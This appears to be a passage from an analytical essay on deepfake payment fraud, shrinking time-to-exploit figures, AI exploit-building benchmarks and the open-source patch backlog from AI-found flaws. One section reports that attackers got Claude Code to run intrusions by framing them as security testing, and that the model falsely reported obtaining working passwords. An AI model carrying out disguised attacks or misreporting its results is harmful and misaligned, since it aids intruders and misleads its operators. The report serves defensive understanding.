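A passkey would not have helped Arup, whose employee was authorized to make transfers. The equivalent protection for payments is a call-back rule. Before paying, the employee phones the person the request appears to come from, using a number the company already has, because a number given in a fraudulent message would reach the fraudster.

A call-back rule can do more than training, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a good deepfake fools 80% of accounts clerks. Training that doubles the share who notice, from 20% to 40%, still leaves 60% of attacks successful. If instead nine in ten clerks call back whether or not they are suspicious, 8% of attacks succeed. But if a request for secrecy persuades half the clerks to skip the call, 40% succeed.

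A rule is therefore weak if someone who sounds senior can override it, and the Arup request was secret from the start. Companies can build the rule into their payment software, so nobody can release a large transfer until a second person confirms it. The fraudsters would then have to deceive two people, one of whom they had not chosen. ThePrint lists call-backs and agreed "safe words" among emerging practices. The case for them rests on reasoning and incidents like Arup's, since nobody has tested them at anything near the scale of the phishing trials.

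Delaying a payment gives people time to reconsider, but it helps only if somebody uses that time to check. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Arup transfers took a week, and the employee believed they were genuine for most of it. A hold alone would have only postponed the loss, but a hold combined with a routine report to headquarters might have saved much of the money. Delays also inconvenience the great majority of customers, whose payments are genuine, so banks have to choose which payments to hold.

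### Making banks pay

Britain also changed who bears the loss. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a fraudster. The limit is £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, though neither exception applies to vulnerable customers.

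The receiving bank's half matters because fraudsters need accounts to collect the money, and a bank that provided one used to have little financial reason to look for it. The rule also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a voice was cloned, so it doesn't go out of date as imitations improve.

In the first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in the claims the rule covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced it. This shows that the rule moved losses from victims to banks, but not that there was less fraud, and three months is too short for banks to have changed much. Critics of compulsory refunds argue that customers who expect their money back will take less care. The deduction and the negligence exception are meant to limit this, but £100 is a small deterrent on a loss of several thousand. The training trials, however, suggest that care achieves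 little against a good deception, so banks can probably do more than their customers to prevent fraud.

The rule leaves large gaps because it does not cover companies of Arup's size or payments abroad, which gives fraudsters a reason to target them instead. It resembles the American change to chip cards in 2015, which made banks or shops pay for counterfeit card fraud. This led shops to install chip terminals, but online fraud grew.

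### Publicity and distrust

News stories about cases like Arup's could protect people by teaching them to tell cloned voices from real ones, or by making them warier of all voices. Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) offers the best evidence on how listeners have changed. They ran an online game in which people judged whether speech clips were real or fake, and compared 1,768 players with 472 who had played an earlier version in 2021.

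| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people catch fakes as well as before but trust real speech less. Under the standard model of such judgements, fakes have also become harder to tell from real voices. If players had only grown more suspicious, they would have rejected more real voices but also caught about 80% of the fakes. They actually caught 71%, so their added suspicion roughly made up for better fakes. They caught only 61% of fakes from commercial voice services.

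The comparison can't show that publicity caused the change. Players chose to take part, and the real recordings in 2026 came partly from different collections, which may have sounded less natural. Lavan and colleagues found clearer evidence that exposure to good fakes makes people distrust real voices. Listeners labelled 81% of a set of real voices as human when the AI voices alongside them were generic, but a second group labelled only 62% of the same recordings as human when the AI voices were clones.

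Distrust leads people to reject many genuine calls, because genuine calls are far more common than fake ones. If one call in 1,000 were fake and people judged calls as the 2026 players judged clips, they would reject about 359 genuine calls out of every 1,000 they received, compared with 273 at the 2021 rate, and would still miss three fakes in ten. People answering real calls would do better than this, because they know what to expect from their friends and don't assume that half of all calls are fake. But some of the genuine calls they rejected would be from a hospital or a bank's fraud department.

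Public warnings about cloned voices seem more useful when they teach people how to respond to a request than when they teach them to listen for signs of a fake. The advice to hang up and call back on a number you already have works equally well however good the clone is, and it delays a genuine caller by a few minutes. It works less well for people who can't easily reach the real person, such as a parent whose child seems to be calling from a stranger's phone. A family password can help then, but only if the family has agreed on it beforehand.

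## How AI shortens the time from flaw to attack

In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers got in through software flaws more often than through voice and email phishing combined. An attacker who uses a flaw has to find it or hear about it, understand what it allows, build a reliable exploit, and choose targets that run the vulnerable software. The attacker then usually has to move through the network to reach something worth stealing or locking. AI now helps with all of these steps, but the clearest improvement is in building the exploit.

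Publishing a patch makes the early steps of an attack easier. Anyone can compare the program before and after the patch to see which part the maker changed. Makers can leave details out of the announcement, but they have to give customers the corrected code. A patch therefore protects owners who install it quickly, but it also helps attackers target those who haven't installed it yet.

The time from flaw to attack has depended largely on how hard the exploit is to build. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes how Mandiant's analysts compared two flaws from 2023, both with publicly available exploits. One, in a payment add-on for WordPress websites, was simple to exploit, and attackers soon ran automated campaigns against it. The other, in remote-access software from the firewall maker Fortinet, attracted immediate attention, but attackers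 took much longer to use it because the exploit had to get past several layers of protection. Publicity was a poor predictor of attacks. There were no known attacks on 58% of the 2023 flaws that the media covered, or on 72% of those with public exploit code. An AI system that can build difficult exploits could shorten the delay that defenders used to have when a flaw was hard to exploit.

### The time-to-exploit figures

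Mandiant's researchers, who now work for Google, have estimated the mean time to exploit since 2018. Many arguments about AI and patching start from their figures.

| Flaws from | Mean time to exploit | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | not given |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | not given |
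| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | not given |

The first three means appear in Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, the fourth in Help Net Security's article, and the last two in the full M-Trends report that Kutscher introduced. The dates sometimes change when the figures are repeated. The M-Trends report gives 63 days for 2018 alone. Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach* gives five days for 2024, although Mandiant's analysis covered flaws disclosed in 2023.

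The mean can be negative because zero-days count as negative numbers. If attackers use nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days, even though owners had ten days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The mean would also be −7 if attackers used five flaws 30 days before their patches and five flaws 16 days after. A mean of −7 therefore doesn't show how long owners have to install a typical patch. Estimating that requires the share of zero-days and the times for the remaining flaws.

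The time from disclosure to first attack got shorter between 2021–22 and 2023. Duo's numbers imply that 93 of the 246 flaws from 2021 and 2022 were not zero-days, and that attackers used 29 of those, or 31%, within a month of disclosure. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, attackers used 56% of the 41 such flaws from 2023 within a month, including 12% within a day. Part of the change comes from the counting, because researchers have had less time to observe late attacks on newer flaws. A 2025 flaw that attackers first use in 2027 cannot appear in the 2025 estimate.

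The mean is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Seven flaws from 2021 and 2022 still had no patch when Mandiant did its analysis, so it counted days for them only up to the end of the year. If it had kept counting, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32, a difference as large as the whole fall from the previous period.

The series covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small minority of all published flaws. For most patches, no attack ever comes, so the figure of −7 days doesn't apply. This doesn't help an owner who can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but it means the series can't measure the danger of leaving an average patch uninstalled for a week.

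AI cannot explain most of the decline. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely build exploits in simulations, even with most defences switched off. Organisations also got better at noticing zero-days, according to CPO Magazine, so some of the fall may reflect attacks that earlier researchers would have missed.

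Attackers also seem to have made more use of zero-days in their largest campaigns. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a finding by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. But the total number of zero-days did not rise overall between 2023 and 2025, while the mean time to exploit fell from 5 days to −7. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track zero-days for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

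### How thin the dates are

Calculating the time to exploit requires two dates, and public records seldom contain both. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's computer emergency centre looked for these dates in vulnerability databases, software makers' notices, catalogs of exploited flaws and reports of attacks. They started with every flaw in their system that had evidence of exploitation and removed those without usable dates.

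| | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Evidence of exploitation | 3,758 |
| Dates for both an attack and a patch | 590 |
| After removing attack dates that mark a bulk update of a catalog | 455 |
| After removing same-day pairs whose order is unknown | 366 |
| Patch recorded first | 307 |
| Attack recorded first | 59 |

For most flaws, the attack date was only the day a catalog listed the flaw. CISA's KEV catalog listed 287 flaws on its first day in November 2021, but attackers had not started using all of them that day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had a first-hand observation, such as an attack on a decoy computer, for only 875 flaws.

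For the 59 flaws with an attack recorded before the patch, the median gap was 7.6 days. Its similarity to Google's −7 is a coincidence. The 7.6-day median excludes the 307 flaws whose patch was recorded first. It also mostly measures the time between a catalog entry and the first recorded fix, which often came from Red Hat, a company that distributes other people's software, rather than from the original maker.

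A single mislabelled source can greatly change the results. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, one data feed recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and this supplied 40% of the attack dates. After they corrected this, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. They found the mistake because they had recorded the source of every date.

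In the public records, the attack came first for 16% of the flaws with a known order, while Mandiant's figure for zero-days in 2023 was 70%. Late catalog entries probably explain much of the gap, since they make attacks look more recent than they were. Mandiant also has dates from its own investigations that no public catalog contains, but nobody outside Google can check them. Mandiant considers its estimates conservative because victims rarely publish when an attack began. The direction of the trend is therefore believable, but a change of a few days from one year to the next is weak evidence.

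Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also object to averaging zero-days with flaws that attackers first used after the patch, and report a separate median for each group. An earlier study they cite shows how misleading a mean can be. The median time for exploit code to appear in public was 2 days, while the mean was 91.

### What AI models can build

Tests of AI models measure exploit-building more directly. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released in April only to selected organisations.

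ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' programs in Chrome and many other applications. The AI model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, much the same information an attacker has on the day a patch comes out. Software then checks how far the model's exploit gets on a scale of 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any program the attacker likes.

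Mythos Preview reached the top for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, although one did for two flaws when run with specially built software. Every model could trigger the flaws, but they differed in their ability to turn them into attacks. Most got stuck at V8's sandbox, a barrier that stops a flaw in one part of the program from giving access to the rest. Mythos Preview got past it in more than half the cases. For one flaw, it built a far more reliable exploit than any published one, using an approach that a benchmark author and another expert had discussed and rejected as too complex.

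ExploitGym, a test from several universities, is broader. It has 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other common programs. Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports the test developers' estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow such an exploit, which means Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the feasible ones. The test also switched off several protections that real systems use, so the success rate against a well-configured target would be lower.

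The third test, SCONE-bench, requires the model to find the flaw as well. Its targets are smart contracts, small programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The updated version has 12 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the thefts. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation within eight attempts each, taking a total of $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. Smart contracts are much shorter than a browser's code and are often public, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary software.

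Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as exceptional, and some people suspected it of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did about as well on many tests and had not caused a disaster. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The sceptics' view was reasonable, because some of their comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

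Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but Anthropic had given defenders up to $100 million in credits to search with the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

There is also some evidence on how well AI models can move through a network. Britain's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a complete attack without help. Mythos Preview completed one of these, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

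These tests don't include defenders who notice the intruder and react, and in two of the three exploit tests the model is told which flaw to use. They are therefore better evidence about the work of turning a patch into an exploit than about whole intrusions. Still, the time that work took used to help defenders. Cheng and colleagues expected similar models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

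### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few decisions, such as whether to use stolen data. The group relied mainly on common, freely available tools, and got the model to carry out the attacks by presenting them as legitimate security testing.

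Anthropic could see what its own model, Claude, did, so its account is strong evidence of the automation. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed to the successes, which may not match its share of the work. Claude's output also included false reports of obtaining working passwords, so the operators had to check it.

Mandiant's investigators saw a more modest role for AI that year. Their *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers using it to work faster, especially in the early stages of researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. It also describes intrusions that became much faster because criminals reorganised how they work together, which did not require AI. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second gang, which might lock the victim's files. The median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more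 than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second gang's software during the break-in.

By late 2026 the official account had changed. On 30 November CISA published an alert about *agentic offensive frameworks*, toolkits that let language models carry out stages of an intrusion on their own. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five such toolkits and reports that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. Canada's Cyber Centre helped write the alert, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026).

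CISA judges that the frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organisations, and try more routes into each one, without changing the techniques they use or the flaws they target. The assessment comes from people who responded to the incidents, but CISA published no details of any case and didn't say how many there were. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, but CISA has published nothing that shows which of these, if any, involved the frameworks.

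### Whether patch schedules are obsolete

Some security specialists think these developments have made routine patching too slow to matter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says attackers work in minutes and cites a survey in which half of organisations took five or more days to patch or couldn't say how long they took. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and aimed it at government customers. "Nine hours is faster than most patch approval processes even convene," he said. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said the KEV catalog needs updating because owners of widely used internet-facing products can no longer wait as long for proof that attackers are using a flaw.

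The opposing view is that slow patching and other ordinary failures matter more than AI. Mandiant's conclusions about the 2025 intrusions, Verizon's patching figures and CISA's judgement that attackers are using the same flaws as before all fit this view.

Cohen's example is weak evidence of a new era. He described one attack, and the Axios article doesn't establish that the attacker used AI. Attackers have long been able to target simple flaws within a day, as they did with Heartbleed in 2014. If the benchmark results carry over to real attacks, AI will let attackers exploit difficult flaws that quickly too.

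The date of the first attack matters less than it seems, though, because the first attacker doesn't reach everybody at once. Suppose attacks begin on day *s* after a patch, attackers then have a daily chance *r* of reaching any given vulnerable system, and the patch half-life is *h* days. Among owners who will eventually patch, the share that attackers reach first is

2^(−s/h) × r / (r + 0.69/h).

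The first factor is the share of systems still unpatched when attacks begin, and the second is the chance that the attacker reaches one of those systems before its owner patches it. The values below are invented to show how speed and scale combine.

| Attacks begin | Daily chance of attack | Reached, half-life 30 days | Reached, half-life 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 1% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Day 0 | 1% | 30% | 9% |
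| Day 30 | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Day 0 | 10% | 81% | 50% |

A tenfold increase in attacks does more harm than losing the 30-day grace period for slow patchers, but less harm for fast patchers. Patching faster still helps in every row, though it helps least when attacks are both early and numerous. Cutting the half-life from 30 days to 7 divides the share reached by about 30 in the first row and by only 1.6 in the last. CISA describes the frameworks as working faster and against more targets, which corresponds to a move towards the last row.

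### Old methods run faster, and new methods

Most documented cases involve familiar methods used faster, and familiar defences still work if owners apply them sooner and more widely. CISA's first recommendation is to take systems off the public internet where possible. In the model, that removes them from the table, whatever the attackers' speed. CISA also advises organisations to patch the riskiest flaws first, to disconnect or shield systems they can't patch quickly, and to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in. A federal directive, BOD 26-04, gives agencies a way to rank updates by risk. The following day, the FBI promoted a six-step programme called Countershift. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, describes it as an effort to strengthen resilience and keep essential services running.

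Faster attacks also change who or what has to respond. Even before AI, a security team that reviewed alerts each morning was too slow for a 22-second handover. ThreatRoundup's summary of the CISA alert lists several measures, including keeping activity records where an intruder can't alter them, raising alarms when activity suddenly surges or security software switches off, and rehearsing the response. An automated system can cut off a suspect computer in seconds, but it will sometimes cut off a healthy one, which is easier to accept for an office laptop than for a hospital monitor.

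A few cases involve methods that older defences were not designed for. Mandiant found malicious programs that avoid detection by querying a language model while they run. Anti-virus software that looks for known malicious files is poorly suited to catching these programs, and Mandiant recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead. Mandiant also investigated a program that looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and used them to search for developers' access keys. Companies can monitor those tools and restrict which files they can read.

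A flaw that is hard to exploit may be of a well-known kind, but the exploit may combine steps that no person would have had the patience to work out. Defences that relied on attackers running out of patience will become less effective as models improve. In ExploitBench, V8's sandbox stopped almost every model but failed against one of them more than half the time. Defences such as removing the flaw with memory-safe code or taking the system off the internet don't depend on how much effort the attacker can make.

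## AI that finds flaws for defenders, and the backlog of fixes

The AI models that build exploits can also search software for flaws so that its makers can fix them before anyone attacks. Software makers have already been through a smaller version of this change with *fuzzers*. A fuzzer feeds another program millions of random inputs and records which ones make it crash, because a crash often points to a flaw that an attacker could use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, recall that people feared fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster, and that this happened. Fuzzers such as AFL then became routine tools for defenders, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service uses them to test important open-source software.

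Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect language models to follow the same course. They think defenders will gain most in the long run, but attackers could gain in the short run if AI companies release the models carelessly. Their account of fuzzing describes who adopted the tools but doesn't measure how many attacks the tools prevented. Fuzzers also leave attackers more work, because someone who finds a crash still has to turn it into an exploit, which Mythos Preview can often do by itself. A maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) can confirm a crash by replaying it, but a language model may also report a mistake in the program's logic, which somebody has to think through.

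Language models can find flaws that fuzzers miss. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video and is among the most heavily fuzzed software in the world. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years.

### Whether flaws run out

Finding a flaw protects people only if somebody fixes it and an attacker would otherwise have used it. How often that happens depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose attackers will find 100 flaws in a program, and defenders find and fix 1,000 at random. If the program has 2,000 flaws, the defenders can expect to remove 50 of the attackers' 100. If it has 100,000, they can expect to remove one.

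Rescorla, who had tracked the OpenSSL repairs, raised this doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). From the records he studied, he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they did, the searching was barely reducing the number of flaws left, and publishing each one might do more harm than good. Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using seven and a half years of records for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Reports of flaws in its oldest code were clearly becoming rarer, but slowly, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

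Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The decline that Ozment and Schechter measured was therefore partly a decline in the flaws that searchers could find at the time.

Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla, Firefox's maker, on two searches with Anthropic's models. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox can't have become 12 times as flawed in two releases, so most of the increase must have come from a better or more thorough search. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, nevertheless called the defects "finite" and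 said defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. His best evidence is that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If stronger models only find familiar kinds of flaw faster, the number left to find could shrink.

Programmers keep adding flaws, though, so the supply is unlikely to reach zero. If they add *b* flaws a year and defenders repair a share *r* of the existing ones each year, the number settles at

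N = b / r.

If a program gains 50 new flaws a year and developers repair a quarter of the existing ones annually, it would settle at 200 flaws. Doubling the repair rate or halving the number of new flaws would halve that total. Memory-safe code helped Android by reducing the number of new flaws. Finding flaws without fixing them leaves N unchanged, because *r* counts only repairs.

### More searching on both sides

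Attackers can use the same tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and attacks on software flaws. In their models, when both sides invest more, the extra investment favours attackers while the level is low and defenders once it is high.

A small example with invented numbers gives the reasoning for software. A program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently with equally good tools, so each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one flaw. Defenders fix a share *x* of what they find. Attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that defenders haven't fixed, and the chance of that is

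1 − [1 − p(1 − xp)]^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers get in, if defenders fix everything they find | Attackers get in, if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 99.9% |

When both sides search badly, better tools help attackers, because defenders find few flaws and rarely the same ones as attackers. Once both sides search well, defenders find nearly all the flaws and leave attackers few to use, provided the flaws get fixed. In the last column, the defenders' search becomes almost perfect, but attackers still get in because half the flaws stay unfixed.

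The example leaves out timing, and it probably understates how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw, since people running the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap makes it more useful for defenders to fix the flaws they find, and more dangerous to fix them slowly.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could search their own software for flaws before models of similar ability became widely available. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. OpenAI started a similar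 programme for trusted partners in May.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. One partner, the web-traffic company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those grades. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and another 5,500 from the open-source scans up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical.

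The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiplier is doubtful, because partners that had found many flaws had more reason to answer. The survey figures cover flaws found and verified but do not include the number fixed.

Published flaws provide an outside check, since companies usually publish a flaw in their own product together with its patch. Microsoft's June 2026 release fixed 204 flaws, and its Edge browser received fixes for another 360 from the Chromium code it shares with Chrome (Ullrich, *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*, 2026). Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by 21 large organisations that month and about 2,500 in July. The June total was a little over three times the previous monthly record of about 490, and the July total was about five times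 that record. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) put the June total at more than 3.5 times the record, before Epoch AI revised the old record up from about 440.

The rise has continued, and it extends well beyond those 21 organisations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts every flaw with a CVE number, the standard public identifier:

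| Month | High or critical | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,245 | 3,009 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

Epoch AI cautions that part of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs, and the counts don't separate flaws that AI found from the rest. The counts are still good evidence that large software makers have been repairing far more flaws than before, and each repair is another patch for customers to install.

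### Counting the open-source fixes

Outsiders can follow the open-source part of the project because Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger of its findings. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without giving details.

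The harshest count came in November from VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) set 37,966 findings against 7,349 made public and 217 fixed. Since early September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Anthropic (2026) gives the same total, but its other figures show what happened at each stage:

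| Stage, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that a model produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 5,087 |
| Maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 37,966 are therefore mostly unchecked suspicions, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that hasn't been reported to them. Dividing the fixes by that total makes the result look worse than it is. The 7,349 are ledger entries, and most reveal very little because Anthropic first publishes only a *hash*, a string of characters that serves as the finding's fingerprint. It adds the details once the disclosure deadline has passed. Anyone can then check that the details match the hash, which partly answers the complaint about trust, though only after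 a delay.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference between VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes and Anthropic's 629 to different definitions. VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The rest of the ledger agrees with the dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported and not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The first two groups add up to 5,083, within four of Anthropic's total for reported flaws. The fix counts probably differ because Anthropic updates an entry's status only when it publishes the details, some weeks after the patch.

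Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. This also undercuts VulnCheck's argument that the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, was a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates are a sign of poor sorting instead. Anthropic said in October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November total was 3,225, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so about a third of the reports it had sent may have been repeats.

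Others sometimes find or fix a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, another security company, had discovered and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

The ledger covers only open-source work, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. But those fixes don't help the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and the open-source backlog is large even by Anthropic's own count. The September total of reported flaws below is the sum of the two relevant ledger categories from Garrity's article.

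| | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 1,877 | 4,458 |

Between September and November, maintainers patched another 208 flaws, compared with VulnCheck's 15, while the number of unpatched reports more than doubled.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be right, but attackers never use the great majority of published flaws, and the low count doesn't show whether these flaws were harmless or maintainers fixed them in time.

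### The backlog as a queue

A backlog grows whenever work arrives faster than people finish it. If a project receives ten reports a week and can handle only five, 260 will be waiting after a year, and a new report will wait another year for its turn.

Delays begin before that point because reports arrive in bunches. In the simplest standard queue model, if a project can handle *m* reports a week and receives *a* on average, the average time from report to fix is 1/(m − a) weeks. For a project that can handle five reports a week, that average is one week if it receives four and ten weeks if it receives 4.9. A small increase in reports can therefore cause long delays at a project that had been keeping up.

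The dashboard figures are consistent with maintainers having a fixed capacity to patch flaws. From May to November, they patched about 100 of Anthropic's flaws a month, while reports rose from about 200 a month to more than 1,200. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the newest reports had only just arrived and some of the unreviewed ones are wrong. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure dates from May, when it could include only flaws that maintainers had fixed quickly.

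Maintainers were complaining about bad reports before Glasswing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used file-transfer program, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He ended the cash rewards for reports, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and wrote that debunking bad reports took "a serious mental toll". CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source projects, estimates that each report takes hours to days to evaluate.

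Reports have since become much better. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a test called CyberGym, on which language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Accurate reports create a different problem, because someone has to repair each real flaw. As an invented example, suppose a project has 20 hours a week for security, checking a report takes three hours, and repairing a real flaw takes ten. If a report comes with a sound patch, reviewing and releasing the patch takes four hours instead of ten.

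| Reports received | Hours per report | Reports handled a week | Flaws fixed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% real | 3.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| 90% real | 12 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 90% real, with a sound patch | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

With better reports, the project fixes five times as many flaws but handles less than a third as many reports. If reports keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog grows faster than it did when most of them were worthless. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

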